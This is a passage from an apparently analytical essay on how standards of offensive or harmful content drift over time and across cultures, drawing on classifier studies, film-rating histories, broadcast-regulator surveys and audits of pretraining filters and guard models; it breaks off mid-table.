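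These methods assume that the model is easy to retrain. Gama and colleagues built the new decision tree for the last day's electricity prices from 3,836 records. Training a harm classifier is not much more demanding, as Maini and colleagues used 10,000 annotated examples. But nobody can repeat a language model's pretraining every time a method detects drift. Retraining the classifier changes what goes into the next corpus but not the weights of the finished model.

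The methods also assume that the right answer arrives soon after each decision. *Request-and-Reverify* calls this assumption over-optimistic even for ordinary data streams. In pretraining, no answer arrives unless the developer pays for one, because the writer of a deleted page never learns of the deletion. Mistakes can also last longer in pretraining. A comment filter that follows an outdated standard for a month misjudges comments for that month, whereas a badly filtered corpus harms the language model trained on it for as long as people use the model.

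Giving recent documents more weight in pretraining would not solve the problem either, because it would not update the filter's standard.

### Hate speech classifiers on later text

Researchers have measured how well classifiers of abusive language perform on text written after their training data. Before today's language models existed, *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) warned that automated moderation might reproduce historical patterns that no longer fit a community's norms.

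Justen and colleagues studied 256,173 comments that readers submitted to a large German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. Professional moderators had read each comment before publication and rejected about 6.5%. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. On comments from the last eight months, the first classifier had an F1 of 0.590 and the second 0.632. By June 2020, the scores were 0.473 and 0.572. In a second test, the researchers split the data into five four-month periods and found that F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when a classifier trained on one period was tested on a later one.

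The labels in that study are moderators' decisions at the time, so a change in the moderators' standard could have contributed to the fall in performance, but the details point more towards a change in vocabulary. The sharpest fall came with the pandemic, when "corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April. Classifiers trained on later comments also did nearly as well on earlier ones. If the moderators had begun judging the same remarks differently, performance should have suffered in both directions.

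*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compares random with chronological splits of five datasets and reports drops in F1 of very different sizes. Compared with random splits, training on the earlier posts and testing on the later ones lowered F1 by 16.9 points on English tweets that spanned 33 months, 9.7 points on Italian tweets that spanned 26 months, and half a point on English tweets from a ten-day period. On a Chinese dataset that covered eight years, F1 fell by only 0.7 points, so time alone doesn't explain the differences. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese dataset's narrow subject, sexism, may have limited the drop, or that the language or the way the posts were collected made the difference. Overall, they attribute the decline mostly to changing topics.

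A classifier can lose accuracy too quickly for changing norms to be the cause. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media*, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024) trained hate speech classifiers on tweets up to 3 March 2015 and tested them on tweets from the following eleven days. These classifiers were on average 4.5 points less accurate than ones whose training data included tweets from those days. Part of the gap came from a change in the share of hateful tweets, and the gap shrank when they balanced the labels. They suggest that the rest comes from new events and names.

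### New words and changed judgements

*Hatevolution*, by Di Bonaventura and colleagues, tested 20 models, including newer systems such as Perspective and OpenAI's GPT-4o, in two ways that take time into account. One test scored the models separately on each year of Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks compiled in Singapore. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts. Most models also got worse on hateful posts over that period while improving on harmless ones.

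Part of that decline probably has nothing to do with language. F1 depends on the share of hateful posts in the test, which appears to have fallen from about half in 2017 to 29% in 2022, as implied by the scores of one small model that apparently labeled every post harmless. A classifier that caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 25% of the others in both years would have had an F1 of 0.78 in 2017 and 0.66 in 2022.

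The other test measures the effect of new vocabulary alone. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and, without changing the meaning, replaced a word in each with a newly coined word or a new use of an old one. The correct label stayed the same, so any change in a model's answer counted as a failure. Six of the 20 models changed their answer for more than 10% of the sentences. GPT-4o did so for 9.4% and Perspective for 2.9%.

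They then checked whether the models that did best on four hate speech benchmarks with fixed contents also did best on the two new tests. The eight rank correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable over time. But all eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with a modest positive relation.

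When an old word gains an insulting meaning, a classifier that has learned its old use may miss the insult, and a word list that includes the word may remove harmless pages. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) searched for English words that gained a derogatory sense while keeping an ordinary one. They started with 21,263 candidates and required evidence from American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and online posts from 2001 to 2024. Language models did much of the later sorting, and 19 words remained after a manual check, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "swine".

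*HALTT* is a word list, so it does not measure how often a classifier goes wrong. The count of 19 words is also not an estimate of how many words have changed, because only about 20% of the choices matched across repeated runs of the same language model. All 19 became more offensive, but Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources. Newspapers seldom printed abuse, so the search was unlikely to find an old slur that had since become harmless.

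None of these studies measures the effects of vocabulary and changed judgement separately, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues say they did not try to. The evidence is stronger for changes in vocabulary, topics and the share of hateful posts. In most of the datasets, a single annotation project labelled both old and new posts, so the labels could hardly reveal a change of judgement between those years. These findings therefore support the claim that classifiers go out of date, but offer little support for premise 3. A direct test needs people to judge the same texts again years later, as film boards and broadcasting regulators sometimes do.

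### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam described one way that judgements of harm might move in a consistent direction. In *Concept Creep* (2016), he reviewed psychology's use of six concepts (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) and argued that all of them had widened in recent decades. They had widened outward to new kinds of case, as when "abuse" came to include emotional abuse and neglect, and downward to milder cases, as when "trauma" no longer required an event outside ordinary human experience. Haslam presented the change as mixed, because a wider concept can identify suffering that people used to ignore but can also lead people to treat ordinary troubles as illnesses.

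His paper reviewed definitions, and later work looked for the same pattern in large bodies of text. *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019) traced five words through psychology abstracts from 1980 onwards. "Addiction" spread from dependence on substances to gaming and the internet, and "harassment" and "trauma" moved towards psychological meanings. In *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?* (2023), Xiao, Baes and colleagues expected the two words to appear alongside milder words over time, but found that the words around them had become more severe.

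If concepts of harm widen, a classifier trained on an old snapshot would tend to keep texts that people now consider harmful. Most of its mistakes would be of this kind, and new labels would show a higher rate of harm. But when the concept of bullying widens, more texts count as describing bullying, and many of them are complaints by the person bullied. The wider concept does not by itself make more texts unacceptable, and a developer who widened the filter to match could end up removing those complaints.

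### When clear cases become rare

People's judgements can also shift within an hour. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers a long series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first about half the dots were blue. When the researchers reduced the share to 6% for some volunteers, those volunteers began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The paper, *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, reports the same effect when threatening faces became rare and when reviewers of research proposals saw fewer unethical ones. The effect persisted when the researchers warned volunteers about it and paid them to be consistent.

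Follow-up studies have reproduced the effect but narrowed its scope. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues varied whether people were told after each answer if it was right. Without feedback, people widened the category as before, but with feedback they narrowed it, becoming less likely to call a doubtful dot blue when blue was rare. In *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022), Levari traced the effect to an older finding that people judge an item partly by its place among others they have recently seen. None of these experiments used offensive language, and slurs, unlike colored dots, have a social history.

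When the texts stay the same, only fresh labels can reveal real drift, but they need care because the mix of texts raters see can affect their judgments. Suppose raters in 2026 label a set in which half the comments are toxic, and raters in 2036 label ordinary web pages, of which perhaps one in a hundred is toxic. The later group might call a mild insult toxic because it has seen so few serious ones, and the developer would record a change in public standards that never happened. Raters who receive regular corrections might make the opposite error and label too few texts toxic. To compare the two years fairly, the developer would have to give both groups the same texts, in the same proportions and with the same feedback.

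## How film and broadcast standards have been revised

Film boards and broadcasting regulators have judged the same kinds of material for decades and published their decisions. Some also ask the public the same questions every few years. Their records are closer to a direct test of premise 3 than anything in the research on classifiers. But the comparison is imperfect, because film boards decide how old someone should be to see a film and broadcasting regulators decide what may air and when, whereas a pretraining filter determines whether a model learns from a text at all.

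### Two ways to see a standard move

One method compares the ratings a board gives the same cut of a film years apart. Because the material is identical, a different rating is real drift, a change in which label is right. Boards usually give a reason for their rating, so the method also shows what the board now objects to. However, the sample is skewed towards films that still sell tickets, because a board re-rates only what somebody sends it, usually a distributor planning a re-release. Ratings are also coarse, so a film can move from the middle of a category to its edge without its rating changing.

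The other method holds the rating fixed and measures what films with that rating contain from year to year. It can cover thousands of films, including ones that nobody will resubmit. But the average content of a category can rise either because the board has raised its limit or because studios are making different films within the same limit. Suppose a board allows violence of up to 5 on a ten-point scale in films for teenagers. If studios that used to make such films at level 2 now make them at level 4, the average rises while the limit stays at 5, which is virtual drift because only the mix of films has changed.

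The average can also rise because the board moves the limit. Suppose the teenage category holds two films, with violence levels of 2 and 4, and the adult category holds three, at 6, 8 and 10. If the board starts to accept level 6 for teenagers, the teenage average rises from 3 to 4 and the adult average from 8 to 9, though no film has become more violent. Averages alone can't show whether the films or the limit changed. Researchers also have to look at which films fall on each side of the limit, and even that can show only that the board's standard changed, not whether the public's did too.

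### American film: from one code to five ratings

The big American studios adopted the Production Code in 1930 and enforced it strictly from 1934. A film that met the Code received a seal, and most large cinemas would not show a film without one. The Code prohibited ridicule of the clergy, sexual relationships between Black and white people, and any suggestion of homosexuality, which it called "sex perversion". The studios dropped the ban on interracial relationships in 1956. In 1961 they amended the Code so that a film could deal with homosexuality if it did so with restraint. Until then, no film about a childhood like the one in the memoir could have received a seal. A classifier trained on the seal decisions of 1950 would have learned to label both interracial relationships and homosexuality as harmful.

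In 1968 the film industry replaced the Code with age ratings, a voluntary system that the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA) ran with the trade bodies of cinema owners and film importers, as Follows recounts in *The sex, drugs and violence contained in MPAA ratings*. Under the Code, a film judged unfit for everyone to see had to be cut or go without a seal, whereas the ratings indicated who should see it. Of the 29,791 films the association rated over the next fifty years, most received an R, which requires anyone under 17 to come with an adult, according to a Los Angeles Times report quoted in Movie Mom's *The MPAA Reveals Some Details of its Famously Secretive Rating System*. A pretraining filter that deletes what it flags is more like the Code than the ratings.

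The Motion Picture Association of America added PG-13 in 1984, between PG and R, after parents complained about frightening scenes in PG films. The new rating was meant to warn parents that a film might not suit children under 13. Researchers have since asked whether films that would once have been rated R are now rated PG-13.

### Ratings creep

Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota compared the ratings of 1,906 films released between 1992 and 2003 with descriptions of their content from two independent guides, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!. They found what they called ratings creep. Harvard Gazette's *Study finds ‘ratings creep’* reports that violence had increased in films rated PG and PG-13, sexual content in films rated PG, PG-13 and R, and profanity in films rated PG-13 and R. Esensten's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent* gives the example of *The Santa Clause*, which was rated PG in 1994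 but contained less violence and sex than its 2002 sequel, which was rated G, the mildest rating. Thompson and Yokota thought that a PG-13 film of their own day might have received an R in 1992.

Much of this evidence consists of category averages, so some of the increase could come from studios working closer to an unchanged limit. The scores also depend on the two guides' reviewers. If they grew more sensitive to violence over the eleven years, later films would score higher even with the same content, and if they grew used to it, the study would understate the change. The two Santa Clause films are better evidence that the limit moved, because the stronger film received the milder rating, but with only one pair, the board may just have been inconsistent.

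*The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System* found ratings creep for violence but not for sex. For the study, researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center coded 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for how explicit their violence and sex were. Both became more explicit after the ratings began in 1968. Violence in R films grew more explicit, and films that would once have been rated R increasingly received a PG-13. Explicit sex rose above its pre-1968 level only in R films, where the system was supposed to put it.

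The two studies disagree about sexual content, but they measured different things. One covered all kinds of films over eleven years and relied on guides written for parents, while the other covered only hits and coded how explicit they were. A film can have more sexual jokes than earlier films without having more nudity. The studies agree about violence, and later research points the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Movie ratings growing more lax, researchers find* (2013) reported a finding that recent PG-13 films were as violent as R-rated ones.

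Jack Valenti, who had designed the ratings in 1968 and still ran the association, called the Harvard study "deeply flawed". He told Esensten that it treated every decade since the 1920s as the same, whereas society had changed and ratings should change with it. His example was *Midnight Cowboy*, which was rated X in 1969 and still won the Academy Award for best picture. The association re-rated the film R in 1971 without a cut, but it had also widened the R category by then, so the new rating reflects both a change in judgement and a broader definition of R.

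Valenti's reply has some merit. If parents had become more relaxed about violence, a board that relaxed with them was doing its job. Neither study can rule this out, because neither asked parents. A survey reported in the Geena Davis Institute's *Movie Ratings* (2015) gives the reply some support. It found that American parents were most concerned about sex and nudity, and much less about violence or any strong language except the F-word. A board that followed them would be lenient where the Annenberg researchers found leniency. But the survey covers only what parents thought in 2015, not what the previous generation of parents thought. Even if Valenti was right, Thompson's practical complaint stands, because someone who remembers what PG-13 meant ten years ago will misjudge what it means now.

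Which side of this argument is right hardly matters for premise 3. A classifier trained on the ratings of 1992 would have rated violent films differently from the board of 2003, whether the board's standards had changed along with the public's or without them.

Another problem with following the public is that people may object to the wrong things. The Annenberg researchers worried about violent PG-13 films because they believed violent media make adolescents more aggressive, whether or not anyone takes offence. The harm from smoking is less disputed. Smoking appeared in 79% of the films Thompson and Yokota studied, but the association did not give it as a reason for any of the ratings. The association began to consider smoking only in 2007, decades after doctors had established that it was harmful.

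### The same film, rated again

The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) revises its guidelines every four to five years after consulting the public. For the latest revision it consulted 12,000 people during 2023, and the new guidelines came into force in May 2024. BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* describes both stricter and looser standards. Among the stricter ones, violence may now need a higher rating in any age category, especially where a scene is intense. Sex scenes like those the 2019 guidelines allowed for twelve-year-olds are now more likely to be rated 15. Parents also worried that children would repeat sexual or misogynistic insults, which may now raise a rating too.

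The public had become more relaxed on other points. People were slightly more accepting of cannabis in films for twelve-year-olds, as long as it was not detailed, glamorised or frequent, and they thought the rules on solvent abuse were too cautious. They also accepted more lenient treatment of some sexual references at the border between the 15 and 18 ratings, particularly in comedies. Within five years, then, the standard for sexual content had become stricter for what a film shows but looser for what its characters say, and a filter with a single score for sexual content could not have followed both changes.

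When a distributor resubmits an old film, the BBFC judges it by the current guidelines. *Mary Poppins* was rated U, suitable for anyone aged four or over, until its distributor resubmitted it for a sixtieth anniversary release. According to the BBFC's *Meeting of the Statutory Classifiers* (2024), the film was raised to PG because an elderly admiral twice uses an old derogatory name for the Khoekhoe people of southern Africa, once about chimney sweeps with soot on their faces. No character disapproves of the word, and under the guidelines discriminatory language is unlikely to be acceptable at U unless the film clearly disapproves of it.

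This is almost entirely norm drift, since the film is the same and the word was already an insult in 1964. ITV News' *Why has Mary Poppins’ UK age rating been* traces its use as a term of abuse back to the eighteenth century. Examiners in 1964 either didn't notice the word or didn't think it mattered in a film for small children, but later examiners noticed it and thought it mattered.

Other films have been re-rated in both directions. ITV News reports that *School of Rock* was raised from PG to 12A in 2023, partly for discriminatory terms, and that *Jurassic Park* was raised from PG to 12A for violence and bloody images. *Ratatouille* went from U to PG for comic violence and mild bad language. *Fight Club* was lowered from 18 to 15 despite its brutal fights. The BBFC has historically lowered more ratings than it has raised, which suggests that its standards have loosened over time, but may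 also reflect which films distributors resubmit. Distributors gain a larger audience from a lower rating and nothing from a higher one, so they are less likely to resubmit a film that would now get a stricter rating unless a re-release requires it.

### Asking the public about the same words

Surveys avoid that problem because the regulator chooses what to ask about. They are also the only one of these records that measures the public's judgement rather than a board's interpretation of it.

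Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, commissioned research on public attitudes to offensive language in 2005, 2010, 2016, 2021 and 2026. For *Attitudes to potentially offensive language and gestures on TV and radio* (2016), 248 people took part in an online survey, interviews and discussion groups that covered 150 words and gestures. They clearly distinguished general swearing from discriminatory words, which they found the least acceptable of all. *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) had 368 people rate 186 words. It reports that attitudes to swearing had continued to relax, while concern about discriminatory language, particularly about race, had grown.

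The newest wave, in March 2026, was far larger, with 4,289 adults surveyed on 183 terms and at least 1,000 people rating each term. For the first time, Ofcom gave every term separate ratings for before and after the 9pm watershed, the hour before which British television should not show material unsuitable for children. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) calls the findings broadly consistent with those of 2021. Participants again thought society had grown more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discriminatory language.

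That last finding is about what people believe has happened, and people can be wrong about trends. Ofcom also changed its sample, word list and recruitment method between waves, so subtracting one year's ratings from another's would not give a reliable measure of change. But the same contrast appears in three successive British studies with different designs, so we can infer the direction of change fairly reliably, though little about its speed.

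New Zealand's figures are better for measuring how fast attitudes change. The country's Broadcasting Standards Authority has surveyed attitudes to offensive language since 1999. Its *Language that may offend in broadcasting* (2025) surveyed 1,501 adults about 31 terms in twelve settings, from breakfast radio to late-night comedy. It gives the percentage who find each term totally unacceptable in all twelve, excluding people who don't know the term, and includes comparable figures back to 2013 for some terms.

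| Term | 2013 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The N-word | 61% | 62% | 65% | 70% |
| A slur for gay men | 46% | 49% | 53% | 59% |
| A slur for people with learning disabilities | 39% | 43% | 45% | 51% |
| A slur for Asian people | not asked | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| The C-word | 72% | 63% | 57% | 66% |
| A blasphemy that includes the F-word | 64% | 55% | 46% | 53% |
| A compound insult built on the F-word | 60% | 51% | 47% | 51% |
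| The F-word alone | 43% | 39% | 37% | 38% |

The slurs became less acceptable in every survey. The C-word, the blasphemy and the compound insult became more acceptable until 2021 and then less acceptable. Of the 26 terms in the last two surveys, 15 became significantly less acceptable and only one, "mental", became significantly more acceptable. The share of respondents calling a term totally unacceptable rose by an average of about four percentage points in four years.

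*Flippin’ heck! New Zealanders are getting less tolerant of swearing* (Wood, 2026), by the authority's chief executive, describes this as a partial reversal of a softening that had gone on since the first survey. In 1999 a car advertisement that used the word "bugger" caused national outrage. The authority has since dropped the word from its list because so few people mind it. Dropping words as they become harmless is sensible, but it means that comparing the average of the whole list in 1999 with the average in 2025 would miss part of the softening. A fair comparison uses only terms that appear in both years.

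Nobody knows how long the reversal will last. The authority thinks the jump for misogynistic words may be related to recent public arguments, including one over a newspaper column that led to the first recorded use of the C-word in New Zealand's parliament. If so, the 2025 survey may have partly measured a reaction to recent news, and a filter built on it would preserve that reaction along with any lasting change.

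### One rule, three surveys

We can use the figures to work out what a filter would have done under a fixed rule that removes any text containing a term that at least half of the public finds totally unacceptable. This rule is cruder than any modern classifier, but not much cruder than the word list used to filter the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus.

Of the 26 terms that the last two surveys share, the rule bans seven in 2021 and ten in 2025. The ten include all of the original seven, plus the blasphemy, the compound insult and the slur for people with learning disabilities. Taken alone, this comparison would suggest that the standard simply gets stricter.

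The step from 2018 to 2021 looks different. Of the 19 terms for which the report has figures in both years, the rule bans six each time, but not the same six. The blasphemy and the compound insult fell below half, while the slurs for gay men and for Asian people rose above it. A developer who counted banned terms would have missed that a third of the list had changed. The previous section used invented numbers to show how a constant removal rate can hide this kind of change, and here it happened within three years.

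An older list can be as accurate as a newer one. Under the 2025 survey, the rule bans nine of those 19 terms. A developer still using the 2018 list would miss three of the nine: the slurs for gay men, for Asian people and for people with learning disabilities. A developer using the newer 2021 list would also miss three, because it lacks the disability slur and the two terms that had left the list and since come back. The 2018 list was right again about the blasphemy because opinion had returned to roughly where it was in 2018. This recurring drift, described earlier, is the reason to keep old standards when adopting new ones.

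Two of the newly banned terms drew objections from 51% of respondents. The survey's margin of error is about 2.5 points, so the true figure for either could easily be below half. The public probably did become less tolerant of both, since the authority tests for that separately, but nobody can be sure that more than half now object. With a 45% threshold, the number of banned terms would have risen from 13 in 2021 to 20 in 2025, because many terms sit just below 50%. Depending on the threshold, a small shift in opinion can therefore change the treatment of many texts or very few.

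The rule also ignores the setting, which affects people's objections more than the year does. In 2025, 44% of New Zealanders thought the F-word totally or fairly unacceptable from a stand-up comedian after 8.30pm, and 74% thought so when a breakfast radio host said it. That 30-point gap is larger than the change for any term in the table, even over twelve years. Trends also differ by setting. Between 2021 and 2025, objections to the F-word rose by four points for breakfast hosts but fell by thirteen for reality television, where the authority suspects that viewers have got used to foreign shows about adult relationships. All of these answers concern words on air. Someone who never wants to hear a slur from a presenter may not object to reading it in a memoir by a person it was used against, but no regulator has asked people about slurs in books.

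### Which year's rule applies to old material

Regulators who change a standard have to decide how to treat material released under the old one. The American courts faced this question over "fleeting expletives", single swear words that slip out on live television. For many years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had let them pass. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore while accepting an award, it announced that even one such word could be indecent. It then applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast in 2002 and 2003. It also fined ABC and its affiliated stations more than a million dollars for a few seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of a police drama.

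The Supreme Court ruled on the dispute twice. In 2009 it held, by five votes to four, that the FCC had given adequate reasons for changing its policy. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) it set aside the findings against the broadcasters, without dissent, because the programs had aired under the old policy and the broadcasters had no fair notice that a brief expletive or a moment of nudity could count as indecent. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was compatible with free speech.

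Ofcom's *Note to Broadcasters Offensive Language Breaches* (2022) explains that Ofcom judged seven recent cases by its 2016 research, which was in force when the programmes aired, although a newer survey was available by the time it decided. The BBFC, by contrast, applies its latest guidelines to old films. Both practices are reasonable, because a ruling penalises a broadcaster that could only have followed the rules of the day, while an age rating advises parents who are choosing a film now.

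A pretraining filter applies today's rule to text of every age, as the BBFC does to films. It matters little that writers couldn't have known the rule in advance, since the filter doesn't fine them. But deleting a text from a corpus, unlike raising a film's rating, rules out both using it and reassessing it later. After *Mary Poppins* became a PG, any parent could still show it to a four-year-old, and the distributor may submit it again under the next guidelines.

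People who have thought about old works tend to prefer milder measures than removal, and often milder ones than a higher rating. In research that the BBFC commissioned on racism in film and television, participants wanted warnings about outdated language or behaviour in older works, but did not think these works necessarily needed higher ratings. Some parents saw value in showing children such scenes to prepare them for what they might encounter. The study was small, with 70 people in online sessions, and deliberately included a large share of people from minorities, who know most about the subject but don't represent the country as a whole. Participants did not want leniency everywhere, and after the study the BBFC became stricter about the N-word in films for younger children, though it allowed that a documentary's educational value might justify a lower rating.

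Ofcom's 2021 research had a similar result with a larger and more varied group. Participants watched clips that included a 1964 comedy with a white actor in dark make-up and an old game show whose host imitates a contestant's Chinese accent. Many of them did not want programmes like these to disappear completely, and they repeatedly brought up which channel showed the programme, at what time, and whether there had been a warning. The closest thing to a warning in pretraining is the context that Maini and colleagues added to flagged pages.

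### Slurs, swearing, sex and violence

The records differ too much in method to give a single rate of change, but they agree fairly well on which standards change. Standards on slurs have tightened steadily. In New Zealand, every racial slur with a figure for 2018 became less acceptable in both later surveys, and the unacceptability rating of the slur for gay men rose 13 points in twelve years, or about one point a year. The British surveys and the re-rating of *Mary Poppins* fit this pattern.

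Standards on strong swearing and blasphemy have gone back and forth. The share of New Zealanders who found the blasphemous phrase totally unacceptable fell by 18 points between 2013 and 2021, then rose by seven points by 2025. Changes in a country's population can explain part of a shift like this. In 2025, 84% of Christians objected to the phrase at least somewhat, compared with 53% of people without a religion, so a fall in the Christian share of the population would reduce overall objection even if no individual changed their mind.

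Some standards have barely changed. The figure for the F-word on its own fell from 43% to 38% in twelve years, and nearly all of that fall happened before 2021. Ofcom's *Gordon Ramsay's Food Stars USA* (July 2026) found that broadcasting the word at 8.25 in the morning was a clear case of the most offensive language before the watershed, a finding that would also have been expected twenty years earlier. An earlier New Zealand survey, *What Not to Swear*, found that words ranked in largely the same order of offensiveness as in 2005 and 2010, although the strongest had become slightly less offensive. Sexual violence was the British public's greatest concern about films in both 2019 and 2023.

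Standards for violence and sex have followed no single pattern. American ratings became more lenient towards violence over several decades, while the British public asked for more caution about it in 2023. These findings come from different countries and periods, so they don't contradict each other, but they rule out any simple forecast. Haslam's idea that concepts of harm keep widening fits the record on slurs far better than the record on cannabis or swearing.

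The difference between slurs and swearing roughly matches the difference between harm and offence. Ofcom's participants objected to discriminatory words because they connected them with prejudice and exclusion, and objected less to swearing because it was not aimed at any group. A classifier that gives slurs and swearing a single toxicity score combines standards that can move in opposite directions. From 2018 to 2021, the average for the 19 New Zealand terms rose by only 1.4 points, but the blasphemy fell by nine points and three of the racial slurs rose by eight.

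## Differing standards across countries and groups, and platforms that apply one rule to all

Under Premise 3, standards also differ between cultures at the same time. In *The King's Speech* (2010), a film about George VI's treatment for a stammer, his therapist gets him to swear at length because he doesn't stammer when he swears. The American board rated the film R for its language. The BBFC first rated it 15, then lowered this to 12A on appeal, which let children of 12 see it without an adult. Australia's board rated it M, which means it is recommended for people of 15 and over but open to all ages. The American board usually gives an R to any film that uses the F-word more than once, whatever the reason, while the BBFC accepted that this swearing was part of a treatment and not aimed at anyone.

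### The same comments in 21 countries

Film boards apply their own rules, so their disagreements may not reflect the public's. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 comments, mostly from Jigsaw's public datasets, on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". The average rating was highest in the Arab countries, at 1.19, and in Latin America, at 1.13. It was lowest, at 0.80, in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries that included China. Ratings differed by more than chance would explain in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions.

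The differences were reliable but small. The gap between the strictest and most lenient regions was about 0.3 of a standard deviation, so many people in the strictest region were more lenient than many in the most lenient one. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9%, and differences between regions for 0.7%.

Where raters live matters more than those percentages could suggest, because developers average the ratings. Averaging shrinks individual differences but not a difference that all the raters share. If a comment's raters all come from one country and differ independently, averaging *n* of them divides the individual share by *n*. With 11 raters it falls to about 3.6%, the same as the shares for country and region combined. If a developer hires thousands of raters in one country, averaging removes nearly all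 of the individual variation from the overall standard but none of the national variation.

Davani and colleagues gave half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language and let the rest use their own. Ratings differed somewhat less between regions when participants had the definition, but they still differed. All the comments were in English and all the raters read it well, so the raters may have more in common with each other than with other people in their own countries. China's very low ratings may also partly reflect its sample, which was unusually concentrated between the ages of 30 and 50, though the regional differences held when the researchers left China out.

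The country where a classifier is made is a poor guide to whose standard it encodes. Scores from Perspective, an American product, correlated most strongly with the majority verdicts of raters in Latin America and the Arab countries, not the United States. Davani and colleagues suggest that this may be because companies recruit so many of their raters in poorer countries.

### An insult in Hindi and in English

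Some differences in scores come from gaps in a classifier's training rather than disagreement between people. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) found that Perspective scored a short English sentence containing a common obscenity at 0.97, but scored it at 0.10 when they replaced the obscenity with a Hindi insult of much the same meaning. Indians often use the Hindi word when they write in English, and the classifier evidently had not learned it. At any of the usual thresholds, a filter would remove the first sentence and keep the second.

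Perspective also made the opposite mistake of scoring harmless text as toxic. It scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17, although a Tamilian is just someone from the Tamil-speaking part of India. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective overestimated the toxicity of German text in general.

To find such errors without picking examples by hand, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective rated as toxic in each country. They put each noun or name into 33 template sentences, such as "I am going to the movies with a person", and measured how much the toxicity score changed. Then they asked people in each country how offensive the words were. In India, one group of words that raised the scores included "muslim" and "hindu". Indian raters found this group no more offensive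 than a group that barely changed the scores.

Raters in Nigeria, by contrast, found the corresponding group of terms, which included "feminist" and "africans", more offensive than Ghosh and colleagues had expected. If the researchers had relied on their own reading of the list, they would have recorded a classifier error even though local raters partly agreed with the classifier.

### Whose writing the filters remove

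These scores matter for pretraining only if they change what stays in a corpus. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), an early audit, compared the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus with a version made without its word-list filter. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. Only about 31% of the removed documents belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, while other clusters covered medicine, law and politics.

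The dialect figures depend on a program, trained on tweets, that classifies a document's dialect by its words. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt those classifications. Three native speakers of African American Language read documents from the same corpus that the program had assigned to the dialect. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents with the lowest confidence scores, and in only 23% of those with the highest. Many of the documents without such features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% removal rate therefore applies to a mix of texts, and the true rate for African American writing could be higher or lower.

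Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, which select text by language, toxicity or general quality. Thirteen gave lower scores to text in African American Language than to text in what the researchers call White Mainstream English, and so were more likely to remove it. But the test used web documents whose dialect the same program had assigned with at least 80% confidence, and the native speakers had found African American Language least often in that range. Some of the 13 filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to do.

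The other evidence on the word list is stronger. A separate program that looks for grammatical features of the dialect, such as "he running" for "he is running", found each feature less often after the list was applied. The list also did some of what its users wanted, since native speakers judged a smaller share of the text inappropriate or stereotyped in the version filtered with the list than in the version without it.

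Filters unrelated to harm can also favour some regions. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who had made them, then ran ten quality and language filters on other pages from the same sites. Under one widely used set of quality rules, the removal rate was 26% for sites from Northern Europe and 31% for sites from Eastern Asia. Rates differed far more by subject, at 19% for law and 47% for women's fashion. A developer who checked only the harm filter would miss these losses.

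### An audit of four filters and three guard models

The most detailed recent audit puts pretraining filters and guard models side by side. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, took about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and split them into sentences. They ran four filters:

- a list of slurs, mainly racist and misogynist
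- the list of mostly sexual words behind the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus
- a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data
- a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse

They added the guard models Llama Guard from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba and MD-Judge from academic research. They then looked for mentions of gender and regional origin. Four of the seven systems flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences that mentioned cisgender (not transgender) people.

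| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
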